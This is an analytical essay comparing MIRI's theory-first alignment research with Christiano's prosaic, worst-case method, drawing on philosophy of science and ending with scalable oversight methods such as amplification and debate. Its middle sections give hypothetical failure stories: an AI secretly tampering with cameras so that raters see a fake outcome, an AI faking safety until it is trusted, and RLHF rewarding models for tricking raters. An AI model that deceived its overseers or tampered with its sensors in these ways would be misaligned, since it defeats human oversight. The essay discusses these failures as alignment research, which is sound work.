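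A solution in principle can also take decades to become practical. Forty-seven years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue's victory, partly because programmers had to wait for faster computers, but also because they needed new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, a way to skip branches of the tree that can't affect the choice of move. If somebody had solved alignment in principle in 2015, the same delay would put a practical solution in 2062. One precedent is a poor basis for a forecast, but someone who gives extra weight to AI arriving early, as Christiano did, has reason to want theory that starts closer to practical systems.

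Soares also cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out a theory of computation before there were computers to apply it to, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who put probability on firm foundations after centuries in which philosophers' and mathematicians' arguments had led to paradoxes. These cases show that people can sometimes develop theory decades before it is used, but not how often, because Soares lists only successes. A fuller list would include Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which Lakatos thought had dwindled into technical problems about urns.

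### Whether unlimited computing power picks out the right problems

Readers of *MIRI's Approach* argued with Soares about this at length. One, Jacob Cannell, compared AI to computer graphics, where there is no right answer and programmers choose among approximations with different tradeoffs. He suggested testing safety long before superintelligence, on a population of perhaps a hundred child-like AGIs, and keeping the safest designs as the population became more capable. Another commenter pointed out that an AI might behave well only until it had gained trust, in which case this procedure would select for the appearance of safety.

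Soares replied that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have said the same thing about approximation. Their systems used large collections of ad hoc rules, and they could have concluded that the world was too messy for anything better. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, and a whole class of ad hoc methods became obsolete. Soares thought that AI was still missing other equally important tools. Cannell answered that graphical models had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally displaced expert systems almost everywhere.

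Soares then proposed a thought experiment in which we ask a programmer from the future, who knows how to build AGI, how the system forms its picture of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to be able to explain the algorithm. The alternative he mentioned was that the programmer had trained a big neural network for a long time and did not know. That alternative is much closer to the truth for the systems of 2026, which counts against Soares's expectation about how people would build capable AI. But it is no reassurance to anyone who shares his view that building powerful systems without understanding them is dangerous.

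Kaj Sotala objected more specifically that assuming unlimited computing power could direct researchers to the wrong part of the problem. An agent like AIXI can use a single, complete model of the world, so it makes sense to ask what happens to its goal when that model no longer includes carbon atoms. A real system has limited resources and would keep several models at different levels of detail, switching between them as needed. Researchers would then have to keep the models connected so that the system can still find "carbon atom" in the detailed one. Sotala thought that anyone building AGI would have to solve this version of the problem anyway, and that machine learning experiments were the best way to do it. If he was right, the problem does not meet MIRI's own requirement that others are unlikely to solve it.

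MIRI's side knew that the method could go wrong. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would do. But then the agent has to be larger than its successor, which removes the problem researchers wanted to study, how an agent can trust something at least as capable as itself. According to the article, one sign of this mistake is that the paper was too easy to write. The remedy is to say exactly what the simplification left out and require the next attempt to include it. Lakatos thought Newton moved between models of the solar system in a similar way, taking each new problem from the theoretical defects of the last model.

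Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which MIRI published, defends work on idealised problems by describing a world with aeroplanes but no calculus or theory of gravity. Beth, a researcher, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not reach it. Her institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly spherical, airless Earth for ever. Alfonso, a sceptic, keeps objecting that nobody will fire spaceplanes out of cannons. Beth answers that anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

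She also says her institute leaves out realistic detail because a designer with an enormous flowchart of gears and rudders can always claim that his rocket won't go wrong, and nobody can prove otherwise. Mathematics makes a proposal precise enough for someone else to find the mistake. She wants to use it to raise the chance of success above roughly zero, and doesn't expect it to turn 99% into certainty.

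The dialogue makes MIRI's position clear but gives little evidence for it. Readers side with Beth because they already know that orbital mechanics exists and that spaceflight needs it. MIRI's critics dispute whether alignment depends on an undiscovered theory in the same way. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but far from sufficient, and that many of the other problems were at least as difficult. A reader quoted in *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted in 2014 that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. In his experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

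### MIRI's agenda for machine learning

Besides its work on idealised agents, MIRI studied systems that resemble modern machine learning but are much more capable. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out eight problems for such systems, including how to train a system to act in ways that help an overseer assess its work, and how to get a system to notice when its training data leaves the right answer open. Conversations with Christiano inspired some of the eight.

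Taylor and colleagues illustrated that second problem with a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, but it had learnt to recognise brightness, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. The researchers wanted a system that would notice that it had seen no Soviet tanks under cloud and ask about them.

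They kept a very demanding standard of success, seeking guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes at all after a certain period. They judged one existing technique insufficient because the set of possible answers it gives contains the right one only about 95% of the time, and a single error could be disastrous. So MIRI could adopt something like Christiano's assumption about systems while asking for far more assurance than machine-learning researchers normally do.

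### Proposing an algorithm and trying to break it

In 2021 Christiano described his theoretical method in *My research methodology*. He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for preventing this depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano wanted a technique that would work however those facts turned out.

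He therefore alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and trying to think of a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. If he finds such a story, he rejects the algorithm. He also rejects an algorithm if it is uncompetitive, meaning that people who used it would lose out to people who didn't. Without this condition, refusing to build powerful AI would pass the test.

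Christiano gives three reasons why this strict standard might make research easier. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is quicker than working out how it will behave in practice. Researchers can use simple, extreme cases, because the algorithm has to work in those too. An algorithm that meets the standard also has a good chance of working even if nobody can predict what future AI will look like. A reader objected that the first reason was misleading, because an algorithm passes only if every plausible failure story is ruled out. Christiano replied that researchers were still a long way from an algorithm without an obvious failure story, and that until they had one they could go through candidates quickly.

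His first example is human feedback. An AI sees the world through cameras. Developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and people rate the predicted videos. The AI then looks for plans whose videos people would rate highly. In the failure story, the predictive model understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans involve gaining influence in ways the raters can't see and using it to tamper with the cameras, which then show a fiction more attractive than any real outcome. The AI picks one of those plans because its video looks best. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually but far from certain, though for his purposes it only had to be plausible.

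One reader made the story concrete by replacing the humans with dim goblins who reward a human-level AI for assembling furniture. The AI turns off the cameras, drags in finished pieces from the office next door and turns the cameras back on. The goblins conclude that the AI can make furniture by magic and give it more magical tasks.

A natural fix is amplification, which gives the raters AI assistants that could point out consequences of a plan the raters had missed. Christiano's second failure story begins with an AI that has learnt a model of the world from a vast number of videos. The model can also predict events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer. Finding this model took far more computation than the AI can perform when it answers a question, and the intermediate results were too numerous to store, so the assistants can't split the work of finding it into pieces and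 check them. People who refuse to rely on the model fall behind competitors who use it. But if they do rely on it, the AI may choose a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras, and the assistants have no way to discover this.

Imitative generalisation was Christiano's attempt to deal with that. Instead of letting training find any model that predicts the videos, it searches among models that a person can understand, perhaps with help from assistants. It looks for a model that seems plausible to the person and also lets the person predict the videos. In simplified form, it chooses the model *M* with the highest value of

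log P(*M*) + log P(videos | *M*),

where the first term measures how plausible the model is and the second how well it predicts.

In the third failure story, the best model describes the world in terms of atoms, and the videos can be predicted from that description. The person also wants to know about ordinary things, such as whether somebody has hacked the camera. Adding a statement about those things to *M* can only lower the first term, because adding a claim to a set never makes the set more probable. It doesn't raise the second term, because the description of the atoms already predicts the videos. The search will therefore select a model that leaves out what people care about.

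Christiano found that this story contradicted itself, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of atoms in a world that includes the computer. But the same difficulty returns if the model uses any concepts that are simpler than ours or alien to us. Another reader asked why people wouldn't notice that they couldn't predict anything they cared about and send the AI back to look for a better model. They might notice, but the method would also have to make the search favor the better model, and the naive version doesn't.

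The third story raises nearly the same difficulty as MIRI's diamond problem. In both, a system has a model that predicts its observations very well, but nobody can find the things that matter to people in that model. MIRI reached this problem by assuming unlimited computing power, and Christiano reached it by finding ways that successive proposals for machine learning could fail. That is some evidence that the problem doesn't come from either method's peculiarities, but it is weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would be, because Christiano and MIRI had been discussing each other's work for years.

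When Christiano can no longer think of a new algorithm, he goes back to the failure stories and fills in details, looking for contradictions. He may also adopt an explicit assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. If the stories survive, he tries to combine them into an argument that alignment is impossible in the worst case. He counts such an argument as a second way to succeed, because it would show what makes the problem hard.

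One commenter pointed out that programmers use a similar procedure under the name of counterexample-guided search. The aim is to find a proposal *x* that is safe in every plausible world *y*:

1. Choose some proposal *x*, and start an empty list of worlds.
2. Look for a world in which *x* fails. If there is none, stop.
3. Add that world to the list.
4. Find a new *x* that is safe in every world on the list, and return to step 2.

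The advantage is that nobody has to consider all proposals and all worlds at once. But in programming, a solver can often establish that no counterexample remains. Christiano relies on people to imagine counterexamples, so the end of his search shows only that nobody has thought of another one.

### What Christiano expected from theory

In *My research methodology*, Christiano estimates a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which people can't come up with a plausible failure story. He says the estimate rests largely on a "soup of optimistic intuitions". One of them comes from his experience, which he had described to AI Impacts, that when people can't solve a theoretical problem, they can surprisingly often see why.

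He also thought there was a good chance, perhaps 50%, that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. The two estimates are consistent, and together they make his preference for theory look modest. He wanted to start on paper because that work is fast. He expected practical work to become orders of magnitude larger even if the theory succeeded, and he wanted both kinds to go on in parallel. Experiments would be needed to measure, for example, whether an aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as an unaligned one. They might also reveal facts that make alignment easier.

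His general optimism also did not depend mainly on this research. He told a critical commenter that his hopes for new alignment techniques lowered his estimate of the total risk by perhaps 25–50%. More of their disagreement came from his belief that improvised measures would probably keep working until early AI systems had completely changed the situation.

### How strict a standard to demand

The method depends on what "plausible" means. A commenter on *My research methodology* tried to place it on a scale of five attitudes, with the names of the last two taken from Yudkowsky's writing on computer security.

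- **Naive:** the researcher is satisfied with a story about how the scheme works.
- **Typical-case:** the researcher has tried hard to think of failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
- **Worst-case:** the researcher has tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure.
- **Ordinary paranoia:** the researcher can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
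- **Security mindset:** the researcher also has an explicit argument that the scheme will not fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter expected many AI laboratories to be naive in practice and the better ones to consider the typical case. He thought Christiano considered the worst case, and guessed that MIRI advocated a security mindset.

Christiano saw no sharp line between worst-case thinking and ordinary paranoia. Researchers could start with the most plausible failures and move on to less and less plausible ones. He thought of security mindset as going further in the same direction. If people failed for a long time to find a failure story, they could ask why and try to argue that there can't be one. But he expected empirical research to increasingly replace theory as they went further. On this account, he and MIRI disagree more about how much of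 the assurance should come from argument than about what would count as safe.

The researcher Wei Dai asked why the history of cryptography hadn't made Christiano more pessimistic, since cryptographers write explicit security arguments and attackers have still broken systems that came with proofs. Christiano suspected that the proofs hadn't covered every kind of attack, and that theorists could easily have described the missing ones if anyone had cared to ask. He admitted that concrete cases of subtle and surprising errors might change his mind. Even if he is right, a proof covers only the failures its writers thought to include, which is a problem for MIRI's standard as well as his own.

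A second difficulty is that people may disagree about when a story is good enough to rule out a proposal. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how Christiano could tell, and Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until something proves it implausible. Shah worried that one story would then rule out every proposal, namely that developers can't fully control what a system learns, so it kills them in some new situation. But Christiano requires a story to say what the system learnt, how that helped it do well in training, and why it later leads to killing people. He drops the story if training would have favoured some other, harmless system. Nobody can specify every detail, though, and he agreed that deciding when to stop takes discretion, so two careful researchers could apply the same standard and reject different algorithms.

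### Three choices that "prosaic against theory-first" runs together

Christiano's method has features of both prosaic and theory-first research. He studies machine-learning systems, following the prosaic rule, but works on paper. The usual contrast between the two approaches treats three separate choices as one: what kind of AI system to assume, how much assurance to demand, and whether to begin on paper or with experiments.

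RLHF is a useful comparison because it is prosaic in the ordinary sense. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning a reward from people's feedback, with the stated goal of creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. In practice, developers train a system and see whether people approve of what it does.

| Work | System assumed | Assurance demanded | Where it begins |
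|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein | Any smarter-than-human software, studied as an idealised agent | A formal account of why the system should behave well | Paper |
| Taylor and colleagues | Systems like modern machine learning, but far more capable | Guarantees approaching zero significant mistakes | Mostly paper |
| *My research methodology* | Machine learning, including very capable systems | No plausible story of egregious misalignment, at a competitive cost | Paper, with experiments in parallel |
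| RLHF | Systems that developers can train now | Behaviour that people judge to match their intentions | Experiment |

Christiano's 2021 method is thus prosaic because it assumes AI built with machine learning, worst-case because it looks for an algorithm that works even in the worst case, and theory-first because it starts on paper. It shares only the prosaic assumption with RLHF. It shares a strict standard and a theoretical starting point with MIRI's original agenda, but MIRI studied idealised agents instead of machine learning systems. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* explains that it chose them because little was known about how future systems would work. Christiano dealt with the same ignorance by looking for an algorithm that would work across a wide range of possibilities within machine learning.

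MIRI and Christiano also meant different things by starting with theory. MIRI wanted to understand a problem before proposing a practical solution. Christiano proposes solutions early, expecting most to fail, and learns about the problem from the failures.

These choices influence one another. Researchers can't run an agent with unlimited computing power, so they have to study it on paper. A worst-case standard also favors theory, because successful experiments can't rule out a failure that would appear only in a more capable system. Assuming current methods favors experiments, because researchers can test proposals on existing systems. Both considerations influenced Christiano in 2021, which helps explain why he started with theory but still thought there was an even chance that only experiments would matter.

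## What it takes to credit a rule with a fruitful problem

Lakatos judged a research programme by whether it successfully predicts novel facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it rational to stick with a programme that does so and to work on it. His test applies only to theories, so researchers can't use it to choose a problem. For example, the problem of how to supervise a system whose work nobody can check is not a claim about the world, so it predicts nothing.

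His idea of novelty causes a further difficulty, because a prediction is novel only if no rival makes it and it isn't already conventional wisdom. If AI systems start seeking power in the ways that both prosaic and theory-first researchers fear, that will support the claim they share without favouring either way of choosing problems.

### Reasons to accept and reasons to pursue

The American philosopher Larry Laudan instead measured scientific progress by problems. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he judged a theory by the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, minus the number and importance of the anomalies and conceptual problems it creates. A conceptual problem might be a contradiction inside the theory or a clash with another well-supported theory, so theorists can make progress without any new observation. This measure suits alignment better than Lakatos's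 test. But the subtraction is hard to carry out, because one can describe the same piece of work as one large problem or ten small ones.

Laudan also separated reasons to accept a line of research from reasons to pursue it. He thought scientists should accept the one that has solved the most problems, but could reasonably work on one that was solving them faster, even if it was still far behind. Galileo's mechanics was worth pursuing in its early years, though it solved far fewer problems than Aristotle's. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (Shimi, 2022) makes a similar point about Copernicus, whose sun-centred astronomy did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's. Shimi would not have bet on any existing alignment proposal but wanted people to put more work into many of them.

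The choice between prosaic and theory-first research is about which approach to pursue. Christiano, for example, recommended working on prosaic AGI while claiming only that it had a more than 10% chance. But Laudan advised pursuing the approach with the higher rate of progress, and in 2016 neither rule had much of a record from which to judge that rate.

The philosopher Thomas Nickles used the term "heuristic appraisal" for estimating how promising and feasible further work on a problem, theory or technique would be. He contrasted it with epistemic appraisal, which means judging how well the evidence supports a claim. Researchers may work usefully for years on a model that everyone knows is false, and may find nothing interesting left to do on a well-confirmed theory.

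Later results only partly test a heuristic appraisal, meaning a judgment of how promising a problem is. Someone who took a one-in-five chance and failed may have judged the odds correctly. The record since 2016 is therefore better evidence about which rule produced fruitful problems than about which one a sensible person should have followed at the time.

### Four tests

Four questions can be asked of any problem that people credit to one of the rules:

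- Origin: do dated texts show the rule leading somebody to the problem?
- Tractability: did a measure that researchers had stated in advance improve?
- Empirical fruitfulness: did work on the problem yield results that nobody had before, failures included?
- Relevance: does progress on the problem bear on the original danger, that a capable system with the wrong goals could do irreversible harm?

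To show that a problem came from a rule, a text must be early enough and must also contain some reasoning that leads from the rule to the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how much such reasoning can matter. Descartes thought that a whirling fluid carried the planets round the sun. His theory is a fairly rational attempt to explain their motion, but it looks much more rational if he also wanted to avoid contradicting the Church's teaching that the earth does not move. He defined motion relative to the surrounding matter, so on his theory the earth was at rest in the fluid. Anyone who overlooked the constraint set by the Church's teaching would misunderstand what problem he was solving.

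It also matters whether the problem would have come up anyway. If companies needed an answer to sell their products, they would probably have looked for one regardless of what alignment researchers assumed.

To show that a problem is tractable, researchers have to choose their measure of progress beforehand, because afterwards they can nearly always find some number that went up. A theorist can do this without an experiment by publishing an open question, and a later proof then counts as much as a higher benchmark score. Either kind of progress may be limited to an easy part of the problem.

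Failures count towards a problem's empirical fruitfulness because, as Shimi argues, research usually advances through "productive mistakes". One of Shimi's examples is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Shimi disagreed with ARC's constraints, its statement of the problem and each proposed solution. The problem still seemed valuable to Shimi because it pushed people either to solve it or to explain why it was impossible or missed something important.

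Crediting a rule whenever its problem starts a discussion is too generous a standard for comparing rules, since almost any well-written problem will start one. A failure should count in the rule's favor only if researchers learn something they can use from it, such as which assumption was wrong.

Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics, *Proofs and Refutations*, shows the difference. It follows attempts to prove that any solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. One response is to restrict the claim to solids without holes, but this also excludes some solids with holes that do satisfy the formula. Finding out which step of the proof fails for the frame is more useful. Similarly, an experiment in which people fail to supervise a model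 is fruitful if it shows where the supervision broke down, and much less so if the experimenters merely conclude that their method was only ever meant for easier tasks.

A theorem can pass this test only by leading someone to an experiment or an observation, which puts theoretical work at a disadvantage. Adding the four answers into a single score would therefore be a mistake. A theoretical problem might do well on origin, tractability and relevance, and be worth the effort, even if it had not yet led to an experiment.

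Relevance is the hardest criterion to judge, and critics charge that prosaic problems are tractable because they omit the danger. A reasonable first test is whether a system with the wrong goals could still do the same harm in the same way if the problem were completely solved. If it could, the problem is not relevant.

### What can distort the count

Lakatos distinguished between the internal history of a science, which explains events as reasonable responses to its problems, and the external history needed to explain everything else. His example of an event that needs external history was the disappearance of Mendelian genetics from Soviet Russia in the 1950s. No theory of rationality can explain it, because the biologist Trofim Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin's, had persecuted the field's supporters. Money and staff can also make one line of alignment research look better than its ideas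 deserve, even though nobody has suppressed either side.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates how many people work on each line of research, in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one. It also labels many lines by how difficult a case of alignment the work is meant to handle, and lists some of the past year's papers and posts as outputs.

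| Line of work | FTEs | Target case | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment: adjusting models by optimising their outputs | more than 500, "in some sense" | average | 18 |
| Weak-to-strong supervision: training a more capable model with feedback from a less capable one | 2–20 | average | 4 |
| Debate: AI systems argue before a weaker judge | no estimate | worst | 6 |
| Agent foundations | no estimate | worst | 10 |
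| Tiling agents: how a system can modify itself and keep its goals | 1–10 | worst | 4 |
| Heuristic explanations: ARC's attempt to formalise explanations of what neural networks do | 1–10 | worst | 5 |
| Natural abstractions: how systems learn concepts and whether one system's translate into another's | 1–10 | worst | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda: a mathematical theory of agents and of alignment between them | 3 | worst | 6 |

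The four theoretical lines with staffing estimates add up to between 6 and 33 FTEs. Iterative alignment has at least fifteen times as many, so it could produce fifteen times as many useful results without doing any better per person. Weak-to-strong supervision is about as small as the theoretical lines, so the number of people working on it in 2025 can't explain whatever success it has had. The estimates don't cover how many people worked on it when it began.

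The figure of 500 also overstates how many people follow the prosaic rule. It includes the post-training teams at most AI companies, who would be working on current models whatever anyone thought about AGI. Arb Research says the approach assumes, among other things, that language models don't seem very dangerous and that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. But Christiano recommended work on prosaic systems because he thought nobody would know how to align them.

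The number of outputs is no better a measure. The three people on the learning-theoretic agenda have a third as many outputs as the 500 or more people in iterative alignment, which mainly shows that company staff spend their time on things other than publishing safety papers. The survey also lists some outputs more than once. For example, a paper on using debate in weak-to-strong supervision appears both under weak-to-strong work and under a broader heading for getting AI to help with alignment.

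The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts people at safety organisations and puts the whole field at about 620 active technical FTEs, up from an estimated 300 in 2022. It attributes only 90 of these to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta combined, so it must leave out most of the people Arb Research counted under iterative alignment. The active organisations it classes as agent foundations have 8 FTEs, about 1.3% of the total, and ARC has another 4. It lists MIRI's ten technical staff as gone since 2024 and counts five people there doing advocacy.

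Neither count is precise. The writers of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* say that they lack specialist knowledge of almost all the work it covers and spent only about two hours on each entry. They also say that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which people can already write a paper. This favours whichever rule reaches that stage sooner. One reader reported that the entry on their own group listed three outputs under nonexistent titles and cited a nonexistent critique. The growth analysis lists one organisation twice, and a commenter thought it missed many people at universities and elsewhere who work on safety without using the label.

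The arrival of capable language models matters as much as staffing. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* fits a curve in which technical staff grow by 21% a year, doubling about every 3.6 years. At that rate, roughly half of the work done since 2010 dates from after early 2022, when researchers had capable language models to experiment on. Any problem that could be studied on a language model had a large advantage.

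This was only partly luck. The prosaic rule was a bet that systems built with existing methods would be the right ones to study, and it deserves some credit if its problems were already formulated when such systems appeared. It deserves less for a problem that people thought of only after seeing what the models could do. The need to distinguish these cases is another reason to insist on dated texts.

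Some researchers, including Christiano, followed both rules, so we can't tell from the author's name which rule produced a problem. We have to judge by the reasoning in each text. If a text relies on both rules, the problem should count for both, so it gives no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

People also remember the problems that worked and forget the rest. Suppose one rule suggested twenty problems in 2016, of which four proved fruitful, while another suggested four, of which two did. The first rule produced more fruitful problems, but the second had a much higher success rate. The only way to find these rates is to start from the lists people wrote at the time and follow up every entry, including those that went nowhere.

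### Dividing researchers between rules

Even a perfect record showing that one rule did better would not show that everyone should have followed that rule. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990) that a scientific community can do better by spreading its members across methods, even when they all agree on which method is most promising.

Suppose there are ten researchers. Rule A succeeds with probability 0.6 and rule B with probability 0.2. Five people are enough to give either rule its full chance, and any more add nothing. If all ten follow A, the chance of success is 0.6. If they split evenly and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one rule succeeds is

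1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.68.

The gain comes from moving five people who were adding nothing to A. On B, they have a 20% chance of succeeding in the 40% of cases where A fails, which raises the overall probability of success by 0.08.

The argument fails if B can succeed only where A does. For example, A and B might need the same amount of time before AGI arrives, with a 60% chance of getting it. Given enough time, A always works and B works in a third of cases. Their separate probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.2, but splitting the group leaves the chance of success at 0.6. This is a concern in alignment because AGI could arrive before either kind of research succeeds.

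It also fails if A needs more than five people. If A's chance with five is *p*, an even split succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8*p*, which beats 0.6 only when *p* is above 0.5. If losing half its staff lowers A's chance from 0.6 to 0.45, everyone should stay on A. The calculation also assumes that the two successes are equally valuable. If B would deliver a complete solution and A only a partial one, it might be worth putting people on B even if the split lowers the chance that either succeeds. If B would deliver only a minor result, the extra 0.08 is worth little.

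Real researchers aren't interchangeable either. Shimi argues that gathering evidence from a single angle often has diminishing returns, and that nobody is good at finding every kind of evidence. The field therefore needs a varied group more than ten copies of its best researcher. This strengthens the case for dividing the work, because someone with a gift for proofs may add little to a team running experiments.

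Ambition alone would not keep researchers evenly split between the two rules. Kitcher thought it could produce a good division without anyone planning it, since a scientist who wants credit has a reason to avoid a crowded method. But suppose a successful team shares credit equally. With five people on each rule, someone on A can expect 0.6/5 = 0.12 of the credit and someone on B only 0.2/5 = 0.04. A person who moves from B to A can expect 0.6/6 = 0.10, and leaves B with too few people to succeed. The others on B would then have even more reason to move, so a funder who wanted the even split would have to pay people to stay.

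Where the next researcher should go depends on what that person would add, and a rule's past success does not directly measure this. Theory-first work could be much less likely to succeed than work on current models and still be the better place for one more person, if the teams of hundreds working on current models have already done most of what extra staff can do. It would be the worse place if theory needs far more people than it has before it can produce anything.

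## Scalable oversight: where the problem came from and what the experiments found

On 21 December 2014, two days before MIRI introduced its technical agenda, Christiano posted a short argument about how people might supervise an AI system more intelligent than themselves. Researchers now use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably judge without help. The argument that the prosaic rule leads researchers to fruitful problems depends heavily on this example.

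### An overseer who improves with the agent

Christiano had been thinking about "approval-directed" agents. Such an agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly, so nobody has to define a good outcome for it to pursue. But the overseer's approval is a good guide only if the overseer understands what the agent is proposing, and people want agents to do things beyond their overseers' abilities.

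Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* gives Christiano's answer. By thinking for a long time, a weak agent can oversee one slightly smarter than itself. That agent can then oversee a slightly smarter one, and so on until the available technology limits how smart the agents can be. In practice, Hugh would use Arthur as an assistant while judging Arthur's actions. Arthur would be little help at first, but as it learnt from Hugh's judgements, the two together would judge better than Hugh alone. Arthur would then be trained on their joint judgements.

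The argument is informal, and it depends on each step preserving what Hugh wanted, since small errors could add up over many steps. Christiano nevertheless called this line of reasoning "very promising" in *Recent AI safety work*. He also said there that he had become much more optimistic about soon solving a different problem, a formal version of one piece of the safety challenge. He took his optimism mostly as a sign that the problem missed the hardest parts of AI safety.

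He was already reasoning in a way similar to the prosaic rule, though he had not yet stated it. In a follow-up post, he assumed he had a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm and asked how to build a system that acts in line with its user's values. He wanted systems to become more helpful as they became more capable, and called any failure to do so a failure of scalability.

### From costly judgement to unreliable judgement

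*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano wrote with five colleagues, defines the problem more narrowly, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its owner wants it to maximise how happy she would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours, but she can't spend hours on every training example. She has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can pass those by hiding the mess under a rug.

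*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats scalable oversight as the problem of making good use of a limited number of careful judgements. Its discussion draws heavily on an informal essay from Christiano's blog, according to a footnote. The main proposal was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes but researchers score it on all of them. As a first experiment, the paper suggested giving an agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes of a simple control task and testing whether it learns nearly as fast as it would with the reward in every episode.

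Later work on RLHF built on *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and others, 2017). RLHF became the baseline for scalable oversight because it is clear where it should fail. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what people can do. People can demonstrate how to pick up a block. They may be unable to control a robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but they can recognise a good backflip, which is enough for RLHF. For harder tasks they can't tell good answers from bad ones either, because the flaws are too subtle, so RLHF should fail on these tasks.

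Human feedback can fail in several ways. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), mistakes from haste or inattention are a tractable problem. Raters who can't see the whole situation can't give informative feedback on it. Some examples are so difficult that people judge them badly even with complete information and plenty of time. Training on such judgements can make matters worse, because RLHF rewards a model for tricking people into approving.

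*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the harder problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. The robot's owner could always find out how clean one office was by spending an afternoon on it, but an afternoon might not be enough to judge the work of such a system. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both difficulties, listing the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate, such as long programs and summaries of whole books.

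### Helping a person to judge

Researchers have proposed several ways to extend a person's judgement. Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as an example, and a small version of it shows how each method works. Suppose a woman wants to know how many primes there are up to 100. The answer is 25. She can add, and she can test whether a single number is prime, but she doesn't have time to count them all. She can ask an AI system, but it may be mistaken or dishonest.

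Amplification has four steps:

1. She splits the question in two: how many primes are there from 1 to 50, and how many from 51 to 100?
2. The system answers 15 and 10.
3. She adds the answers and gets 25.
4. Developers train the system to answer 25 directly when someone asks about the whole range.

She can then use the improved system to count the primes up to 200. If she keeps splitting the question, she eventually reaches single numbers, which she can test herself. Because her time is limited, developers also train models to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers. This turns Hugh and Arthur's arrangement into a training procedure. The procedure requires questions that people can split. Christiano's later failure story concerned knowledge that assistants couldn't reconstruct piece by piece.

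*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed recursive reward modelling, which keeps RLHF but gives the rater an assistant. In Bowman and colleagues' loose description, the assistant is a critic. Suppose the system answers 26. The critic points out that this count includes 91, which is 7 × 13. The woman checks the multiplication and gives the answer a low rating. She also rates the critic's comment, and developers train the critic on those ratings. The method helps only if she can judge criticisms better than answers. If a criticism is too hard to judge, she needs another critic.

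In debate, two agents, Alice and Bob, take turns making short statements, and the woman decides which of them has made the most useful true statement. Training rewards one agent at the other's expense, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her figures must add up. Bob chooses the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice divides that half again.

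| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Her figures for the two parts | Part Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 in 89–91, none in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 in 89–90, 1 at 91 | 91 |

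The woman has to check six additions and test one number. If Alice had answered 25 and told the truth throughout, the debate would have ended on a number she was right about, whichever ranges Bob disputed. Doubling the range adds only one round.

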